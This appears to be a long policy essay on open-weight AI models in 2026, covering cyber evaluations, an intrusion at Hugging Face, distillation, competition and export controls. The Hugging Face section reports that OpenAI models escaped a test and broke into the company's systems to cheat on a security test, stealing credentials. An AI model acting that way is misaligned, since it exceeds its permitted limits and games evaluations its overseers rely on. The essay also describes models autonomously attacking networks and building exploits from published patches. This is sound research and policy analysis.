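The next test came within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed before Moonshot published the model's weights. Besides the simulated network, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards running arbitrary code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models.

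| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares abilities and is little guide to what an ordinary customer could get from each model.

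The evaluators called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the difference into months.

Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than in hacking, and The Decoder suggests the reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone distilling Claude would collect few examples of that skill. This may explain Kimi K3's results, but not every Chinese model is weaker in hacking. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026, so it lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

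Developers can also train models directly in security skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work because it considered the model so capable.

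Kimi K3.1 Pro then caught up with a closed model released after the April jump, even though Moonshot had reduced Kimi's hacking skills. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two on new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Each successful attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are far too few to rank the models, but they show that Kimi was not far behind.

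Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had compromised. AISI concludes that open models' lag behind closed ones has "broadly held" while freely available models have become better at cyber tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

### Why the estimates disagree

For GLM-5.2 alone, published estimates of the lag range from about three months to almost seven.

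| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The first figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Much of the variation comes from which skill is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning in September 2026, while Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Results differ between tests even within hacking. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind on an index that combines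 several tests.

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers trained their models on the questions or on similar material. An attacker's targets are not on any public test, so the private results are probably the better guide to real use.

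The measured lag also depends on whether it is calculated just before or just after a major release. Raschka counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days later, because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures leave out the time for which closed developers had equally good models in private.

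Raschka uses an index with a fixed scale so that models from different years are comparable. SemiAnalysis instead divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each. This avoids judging old models by tests that were not written for them, but makes it harder to say whether the lag is shrinking.

A lag in months can also hide how much ability it represents. Mozilla used data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length had been doubling every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind:

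ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model could therefore handle tasks about 74% longer than the best open one. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every 2.2 months, the same lag would mean the closed model could handle tasks four times as long as the open one could. People would have the same amount of time to prepare for a larger jump in capability.

Some estimates of the lag compare countries, and others compare open with closed models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In July, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the gap, either for Chinese or for open-weight models, from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Both estimates could have been right, since Kimi K3 was much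 weaker at hacking than it was overall.

Tests of the relevant ability are more useful than general averages for preparing against attacks. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is the best available, but its tests cover only hacking, so there is no comparable figure for biology.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need free access to capable models at least as much as attackers do. Their best example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

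Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacking models uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code. Over a weekend they stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the combination of signals.

To find out what the attackers had done, Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, work that would usually take days. No stolen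 passwords or attack data left the company's machines during this analysis, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the closed ones had accepted the requests.

The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". When it published the disclosure, it did not know which models had attacked it. Uren explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that the models broke in to cheat on a security test.

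The case shows that safeguards can shut out a legitimate defender at a bad moment, and that an open-weight model can solve the problem. It cannot show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, because that would require counting the attacks that open models make possible. The attackers here used closed models, so the incident gives no evidence of how much damage criminals do with open ones.

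GLM-5.2 was also months behind the frontier, so a law that held back only the most dangerous new models would have left Hugging Face free to use it. Closed developers could offer verified security teams a version that accepts attack data, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But a company would have to arrange access before an emergency, and might still refuse to send its secrets to an outsider. A small company would also struggle to afford the hardware to run a large open model.

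Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can help fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes a reply from Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Delangue is right that a good defence is easy to copy, but Papadatos is talking about installing it, which usually takes longer.

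### Software fixes and biological defences

In principle, a defender who finds a software flaw first has the advantage, because one fix can protect every user and a company can distribute it worldwide in a day. But publishing the fix also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, and attackers can exploit that flaw until users receive the update.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this "patch gap" with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded, and succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. No provider's safeguards intervened. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in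 computing, though the Firefox research cost over $100,000 in total.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about as much again. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so their work helped defenders too. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

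The experiment shows that using the lag to find flaws can also help attackers. Project Glasswing produces thousands of fixes, and each published fix can help an attacker target computers that lack it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until release and delivering them faster. Both browsers already update weekly, but hospitals and factories often have to test an update or stop a machine before installing it, and some old equipment gets no updates at all.

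Biology is probably worse for defenders than computer security, because no one can give everyone immunity overnight. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, to support the warning that defence against a new virus would take years. That programme had its first authorised vaccines within a year, faster than the statement implies. But people still had to make and distribute the doses and persuade others to accept them, and many people died before a vaccine reached them.

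The attacker also has practical work to do, and the 2025 laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners at most modest help with it. Governments can prepare some defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on DNA orders, before anyone knows which virus to expect. These would reduce the attacker's advantage, but they too take years to put in place. So the argument that open access helps defenders is much stronger for software than for biology, and a law could reasonably treat the two differently.

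### Open weights and safety research

Researchers can study an open-weight model in ways a closed developer's API rarely allows. They can measure what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, change individual weights to see the effect, or try to train away the safeguards to test how well they hold. O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered biology models depended on this kind of access, though the team had trained the models itself. AISI says some of its research on understanding models requires access to weights.

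Published weights also let evaluators choose their own tests and repeat one another's work on exactly the same model. The British and American institutes could not fully choose their own tests of Kimi K3 while only Moonshot hosted it.

The open letter that Nvidia organised goes further and claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Amodei replies that the opposite is at least as likely. Each is partly right, because outsiders can find a weakness and propose a fix, but the fix will not reach copies already downloaded. The findings may still help closed models if the two kinds of model are similar enough.

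Much of this research does not need the most dangerous model available. A scientist studying how refusals work can use last year's model. When a problem appears only in the strongest systems, a substitute is harder to find, and a developer could let researchers work with the weights on secure computers. This would preserve most of the scientific value, but the developer would choose who gets access and perhaps what they may publish.

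### What a few months are worth

People draw opposite conclusions from the short lag. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". If another open model will arrive within months, blocking one achieves little, and the effort would be better spent on security. Those who want limits reply that a delay of a few months gives time for that security work.

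The two sides often measure different delays. The lag behind closed models is the amount of warning defenders get. Blocking one open model extends that warning only until another developer publishes one as good. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 in late August, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have replaced it on 4 November, about ten weeks later, unless another developer had come first. All six Firefox versions in the patch-gap experiment came out during those ten weeks, so the delay could have protected real users. A rule that applied to every developer would gain more time than one that stopped only Z.ai, but it would need China's cooperation.

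Whether extra time is useful also depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first reaches a dangerous ability, and attackers get the same ability when an open model matches it. Defenders are then exposed for

exposure = time needed for defence − lag, or zero if the lag is longer

The figures in this table are invented.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 5-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag |
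|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a browser | 1 month | None | None |
| Updating a hospital's systems | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Preparing for an engineered virus | 36 months | 31 months | 30 months |

The extra month doesn't help the browser's users, who are already safe. It cuts the hospital's exposure by a quarter, which is a good argument for delay if the hospital uses the time. It cuts exposure to the virus by only about 3%. Someone who thinks mainly about epidemics could conclude either that a month is hardly worth the trouble or that such a model should stay closed for years.

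The case for delaying a release is strongest when defenders have a specific task they can finish in the time gained. A government that delays a release without giving hospitals the money and staff to update their systems would get the drawbacks of the restriction and few of its benefits.

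## Competitiveness: markets, China and dependence

Limiting open releases also has a commercial cost, which opponents usually describe by making three claims without separating them. They say that open weights keep the AI market competitive, that limits would drive the world's developers to Chinese companies, and that countries without a leading laboratory need open weights to avoid depending on foreign laboratories. These claims can conflict. For instance, a cheap Chinese model makes the American market more competitive but also makes American companies more dependent on China.

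### The Kimi K3 dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for website code, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

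On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he also reported finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, meaning telltale patterns that a model picks up by training on another model's answers. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Truth on the Market reports that the accusation included using a platform designed to evade detection and reaching export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip allegation by late July, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

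Officials had already considered broader measures. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes an Axios list that includes trade restrictions on several Chinese laboratories, an official warning against their models, and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

The industry published an open letter on 24 July in reply to this talk. The first signatories were Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies (CEPA, *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

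The letter Microsoft published argues that start-ups and universities can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It predicts that open weights will increase competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as model developers, and keep customers from being locked into one provider. It gives no prices or market shares to support these claims. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

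Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised. Dario Amodei replied to the letter the same day in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He objected on safety grounds, and asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and on chip smuggling.

The White House left open-weight models out of its August testing framework, and by September, according to Mozilla, it had decided against banning Chinese models. That month it set up a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. The Energy Department has been promoting American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

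### Open weights and prices

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable machines can run the model and sell access to it. Hosts then compete with one another, and closed developers have to offer something better or charge less. This works only if open models can replace closed ones for a good share of the work, customers can switch easily, and somebody keeps paying to train models and give them away.

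Evidence on prices mostly supports the claim. Willison (2026) found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at the same $3 per million input tokens. Customers could therefore change supplier without changing model. But the nearly identical prices suggest that the companies were not competing much on price. K3's licence may be part of the reason, since it requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence, has no such requirement.

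GLM-5.2 also cost less to use than comparable closed models in AISI's hacking tests, though hacking is only one kind of work. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much closed developers have cut their prices because of open rivals.

The continued supply of free models is the least secure part of the argument. Interconnects explains that Chinese laboratories originally published their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cheung and Wang add that open weights partly make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for. Once a company has won its customers, or a country has enough chips, it has much less reason to give models away.

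### Dean Ball's argument about investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made the opposite claim about competition. In a widely discussed post on Kimi K3, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, and was surprised that people who want faster progress favor them. Ball also warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. Scientific American quotes Ball calling that future "a dystopian hellscape".

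The reasoning behind the word "decelerationist" is ordinary economics. A frontier laboratory spends a fortune on training and earns it back while its model has no cheap equal. A shorter lag shortens that period:

profit = a × lag + b × (model's commercial life − lag) − training cost

Here a is the monthly profit from selling the model before an open one matches it, and b is the monthly profit afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $10 billion, the model sells for 12 months, a is $1.5 billion and b is $0.5 billion. With a lag of nine months the laboratory makes $5 billion, but with a lag of four months it only breaks even, and investors would hesitate to fund the next model.

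Interconnects accepts the mechanism but disputes how strong it is and whether its effects are bad. It expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies anyway, and it welcomes slower progress at the frontier because that leaves more time to solve hard problems while cheap models spread through the economy. Truth on the Market replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. A bank or factory that saves money on AI can spend it on something else, and that gain does not appear in an AI lab's accounts.

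Closed rivals also cause part of the loss. If another closed laboratory caught up after four months and cut the first one's profit to $1 billion a month, the first would make $4 billion in the example. Open weights would then account only for the fall from $4 billion to zero. In practice, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another so often that none of them can count on a nine-month lead. And in May 2026, when strong Chinese open models had been available for some time, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. So Ball is probably right about the direction of the effect, but there is little sign so far that it has left frontier laboratories short of money.

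Ball's prediction about the state deserves more attention than the word "communism" brought it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors dislike giving the product away. Hedlin proposes that the federal government commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and would own none of the companies. Even so, a supporter of open weights is proposing public money for free AI, which is partway to the arrangement Ball expects.

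### What each party stands to gain

Nearly everyone in the argument has a financial stake in it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which all signed the letter, sell chips to whoever runs a model, and more people run models when they are free. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to models they did not have to train. Application companies such as Replit, another signatory, want to pay less for the models they use.

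Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted on 22 July that these companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Google and OpenAI signed the letter a few days later, even though both depend mainly on closed models. They had little to lose by signing, since the letter doesn't ask them to change what they sell. Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had not signed.

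These interests are a good reason to ask both sides for figures, and neither supplied many, but they don't make either side wrong. Nvidia would profit from cheaper AI whether or not it is good for hospitals, and Anthropic would profit from a rule that stopped a dangerous release even if the danger were real. Amodei argued against Anthropic's commercial interest on one point when he opposed a ban on Chinese models, since the ban would have shielded the company from competition.

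### Whose models developers build on

Most organisations will never train a large model and have to build on someone else's. Opponents of limits argue that if American law made it hard to publish weights, developers would use Chinese ones, and China would gain customers and influence over technical standards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would cede leadership to other countries.

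Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that China has passed the United States in both monthly and total model downloads, and that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Just Security itself cautions against reading too much into these numbers, because downloads do not automatically become products or revenue. Downloads also do not measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times and a host may fetch it once to serve a million people. A derivative can be a hospital's diagnostic tool or a student's weekend project. Small models attract downloads more easily than large ones because they run on ordinary computers, so the totals are weak evidence of who uses the strongest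 models.

Business adoption is harder to measure. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open models now account for the majority of global AI workloads, but the figure comes from an aggregator website and is too weak to base policy on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, which suggests that many were tempted. In December 2025, Stanford HAI advised policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models, which is still good advice a year later but remains hard to follow.

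China also took its lead while American developers were free to publish almost anything. Developers turned to Qwen because Alibaba, DeepSeek and others kept releasing good models, while OpenAI and Google chose to keep their best ones closed. A legal limit could widen that lead, but lifting every limit wouldn't reverse it, because OpenAI could still keep GPT-6 closed.

It is also unclear how much China earns from its lead. Just Security predicts that the country whose models the world builds on will collect the commercial returns. But when weights are permissively licensed, much of the money goes to whoever hosts the model, which can be an American company. China is more likely to gain influence. A developer who has built tools around Qwen will probably try the next Qwen first, and will inherit whatever behavior Alibaba trained into it.

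### Does free release help a rival?

An older argument for limits concerns the opposite risk, that rival states would use American models. The strongest open-weight models were American when NTIA studied them in 2024, and NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations* warned that rivals could build them into military and intelligence systems. Open models suited this use because they were cheap and could run where network connections were poor.

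By 2026 the position had largely reversed, and an American open model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives Beijing little it doesn't already have. If Claude Fable 5.2 were published, however, Chinese laboratories could study its weights directly and use it to produce unlimited training data, with no provider monitoring their use. The argument from military rivalry therefore applies only to a handful of the most capable models, which their owners show no wish to publish.

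Amodei goes further and calls open release "irrelevant" to his main worry, that an authoritarian government will have better models than America's. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He would rather restrict chips. CEPA similarly treats computing power as the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close in capability. If they are right, limiting American open weights does little to keep China behind.

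### How much distillation explains

If Chinese laboratories owe their progress to copying American models, the United States could slow them by stopping the copying. Amodei says that copying a model by distillation takes far less computing than training one from scratch. On this account, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

According to Interconnects, distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" to Kimi K3. Moonshot itself credits changes to the network's design and training, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 in its use of computing power. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions for fraudulent copying, also believes that Washington overrates distillation. He argues that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a new approach to reinforcement learning, and that ending distillation attacks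 would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

The evidence does not settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that a preliminary score puts K3 exactly on their existing trend line, so it was not a sudden leap. But Chinese laboratories may have been distilling all along, in which case the trend line already includes the benefit. K3 is relatively weak at hacking. This fits distillation from Claude, whose filters block hacking, but it would also fit a company that hadn't trained its model for hacking. Watermarks could show that copying happened, but not how much of the model's ability came from it.

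Distillation seems to save laboratories time and chips, with the largest savings for those that have good engineers but too few chips. That describes Moonshot quite well, which may be why both sides find support in the same model.

Distillation is a poor reason to restrict open weights, however much of it occurs. Moonshot could have copied Fable and kept K3 closed, and Anthropic would still have lost the work. Publication adds to the commercial damage because it makes the copied abilities free to everyone, but the wrong is the use of fake accounts and the breach of terms of service. Fedasiuk and the letter's signatories nearly agree on this. Fedasiuk adds that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, since any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Critics quoted by Axios say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain after its $1.5 billion settlement over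 pirated books. They may be right, but the settlement has no bearing on what Moonshot did.

### Countries without a leading laboratory

American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each, according to a count that Hedlin cites. Most governments therefore have to choose whose models to rely on. If they rely on a closed model, either the developer or its government can cut off their access.

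The risk of losing access to American models became real in June 2026, when US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. According to Lawfare, it was the first time Washington had applied such controls to a model instead of to chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

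Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the controls. The controls may have prompted the advertising, but models take time to train, so the projects themselves must already have been under way. Still, Washington had given them a selling point. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, speaking at a panel that month, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" come to prefer Chinese open-weight models.

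Open weights protect a country against losing the model it has, but give it no claim on the next one. If a country's supply of new weights stopped and Mozilla's trend continued (task length doubling every 5.5 months, open models 4.4 months behind), after a year its best model would be 16.4 months behind:

2^(16.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 7.9

Frontier models would then handle tasks about eight times as long as the country's model could. The old model would still translate documents and answer residents' questions in Rio, but it would be a poor defence against attackers with newer models.

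According to CNAS, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release. In a speech that same month, President Xi Jinping had urged the world to encourage open source, but Webster points out that he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable.

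The draft export controls followed two weeks later. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Rio would therefore keep its Qwen model. But open-source exports would still need a licence, which Beijing could presumably refuse for a future model.

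The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS took it more seriously in his October paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The draft's wording leaves room for such a shift, but its exemptions suggest that Beijing wants the option of restricting open-weight releases more than it wants to restrict them now.

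To use open weights, a country also needs chips, data centres and people who can run the model. An estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, according to Hedlin, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 already runs on Chinese systems with Alibaba and Huawei chips. A government that downloads K3 may therefore end up renting American machines or buying Chinese ones. Another article in Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia some twenty years ago. The equipment established those companies in the country, and Ethiopia then needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some control over a network it could no longer do without.

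The comparison with telecoms is imperfect, because a customer can replace one open model with another far more easily than it can replace a phone network. For such countries, the main benefit of open weights is that they make dependence on a supplier easier to escape, provided that more than one supplier still publishes models. If Chinese companies closed their strongest models, the main alternatives would come from Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, and an American limit on releases would remove most of those.

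### Which limits would only move users elsewhere

Opponents of limits often argue as if any limit in one country would send users to another country's models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether controlling one provider controls the ability itself or only who can get it easily, and the answer depends on whom the limit binds.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Where users could go |
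|---|---|---|
| The US stops American developers from publishing strong weights | American developers | Chinese open models, or Mistral's |
| The US stops American companies from using Chinese models | American companies | American models, perhaps at a higher price; users abroad carry on |
| The US puts conditions on hosting Chinese models | Hosts in the US | Foreign hosts or their own machines |
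| A country sets the same rule for every model offered there | Every supplier that wants that market | Only copies from outside the market |
| China restricts exports of its strongest models | Chinese developers | American and European models |
| The US and China adopt matching rules | Nearly all of today's frontier developers | Very few places, until another country catches up |

A limit on American developers alone would push users toward Chinese models, as opponents fear, at least when the restricted models are no better than the Chinese ones. If a law had kept Amazon's Ergo private, for instance, its users could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model, so Amazon would have lost customers and the law would have protected nobody. A law that stopped Anthropic from publishing Fable 5.2 would work until another developer caught up, because users would have no equal model to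 turn to.

Most developers would not notice a limit that applied only to the strongest models. Models far below the frontier can sort invoices or summarise medical notes, and a rule with a high threshold would not cover them. The 41% of downloads that went to Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to how many users the rule would displace. Such a rule would matter more to companies that need the best model they can get, such as those building coding agents, and to security teams that cannot send their data to a closed provider.

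A rule that applies to everyone who supplies a market avoids giving foreign developers an advantage there. The EU's AI Act is such a rule, and the mandatory testing that Amodei proposes would be another. Developers have more reason to comply when the market is worth more to them. Alibaba wants European and American customers and would probably comply, but a small laboratory that earns nothing abroad could ignore the rule or exclude the country in its licence. Either way, people there could still get copies from elsewhere. The rule would work reasonably well on companies, because they have auditors and lawyers, but badly on criminals.

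The claim that limits would push users to Chinese models combines a commercial worry with a security one. American developers lose sales if honest businesses switch, but a rule that applies to all suppliers in the market, including Chinese ones, largely prevents that. If attackers switch, the rule has failed at its purpose, and only limits on developers everywhere would help.

Amodei acknowledges that such limits would need China's participation. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because Beijing has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Hedlin sees a reason for the United States to keep publishing strong open models in the meantime. If it proposed common rules for open weights but had no open models for them to affect, China could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. China's draft controls make agreement somewhat more likely, since both governments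 have now shown they are willing to restrict their own companies' models. So far, though, they have acted separately, and neither has made its restrictions conditional on the other's.

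## Proposals for testing before release and a power to block

A rule that applies to every supplier in a market needs a way to identify models that are too dangerous to publish. The leading proposal is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills to set up such a system. The bills differ on who does the testing and what happens to a model that fails.

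### Why open weights need a stricter test

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting by pointing out that the United States has long regulated products that affect health and safety before they go on sale. The comparison holds for closed models, which a developer can recall much as a carmaker recalls cars. With open weights, a mistake in the test lasts much longer:

expected harm from a mistake = chance the test misses a danger × harm per month × months until the harm stops

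Suppose, with invented figures, that a test misses one dangerous model in ten and that misuse of such a model causes $10 million of harm a month. If a closed developer notices and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is $1 million. If copies of an open model stay useful to attackers for two years, the expected harm is $24 million. To reduce that to $1 million, the test could miss only one dangerous model in 240. The monthly harm would probably differ between open and closed models too, since nobody monitors private copies, but the example shows why a law might reasonably require more testing of an open release than of a closed one with the same abilities.

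Evaluators also have to test modified versions of an open model that other people could make, including versions with the refusals trained away and versions trained further on dangerous subjects. The law would have to state how much money and skill evaluators should assume an attacker has. If they assumed unlimited money, no release would pass, because such an attacker could train a dangerous model from scratch. The million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss is a sensible starting point, but the same money will buy more as methods improve, so a model that only just passes may not stay safe for long.

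### Anthropic's proposal and the charge that it amounts to a ban

Dario Amodei had earlier appealed to Congress for developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026 he went further and called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks in models from any country. Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, and that whether open models are riskier should be established by testing "rather than be decided in advance".

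Critics suspect that the result would still be a ban. Filters and monitoring could help a closed model pass but not an open one, and if evaluators assume that users will remove an open model's refusals, every highly capable open model might fail. Anthropic would then lose its open competitors even though it had not asked for a ban.

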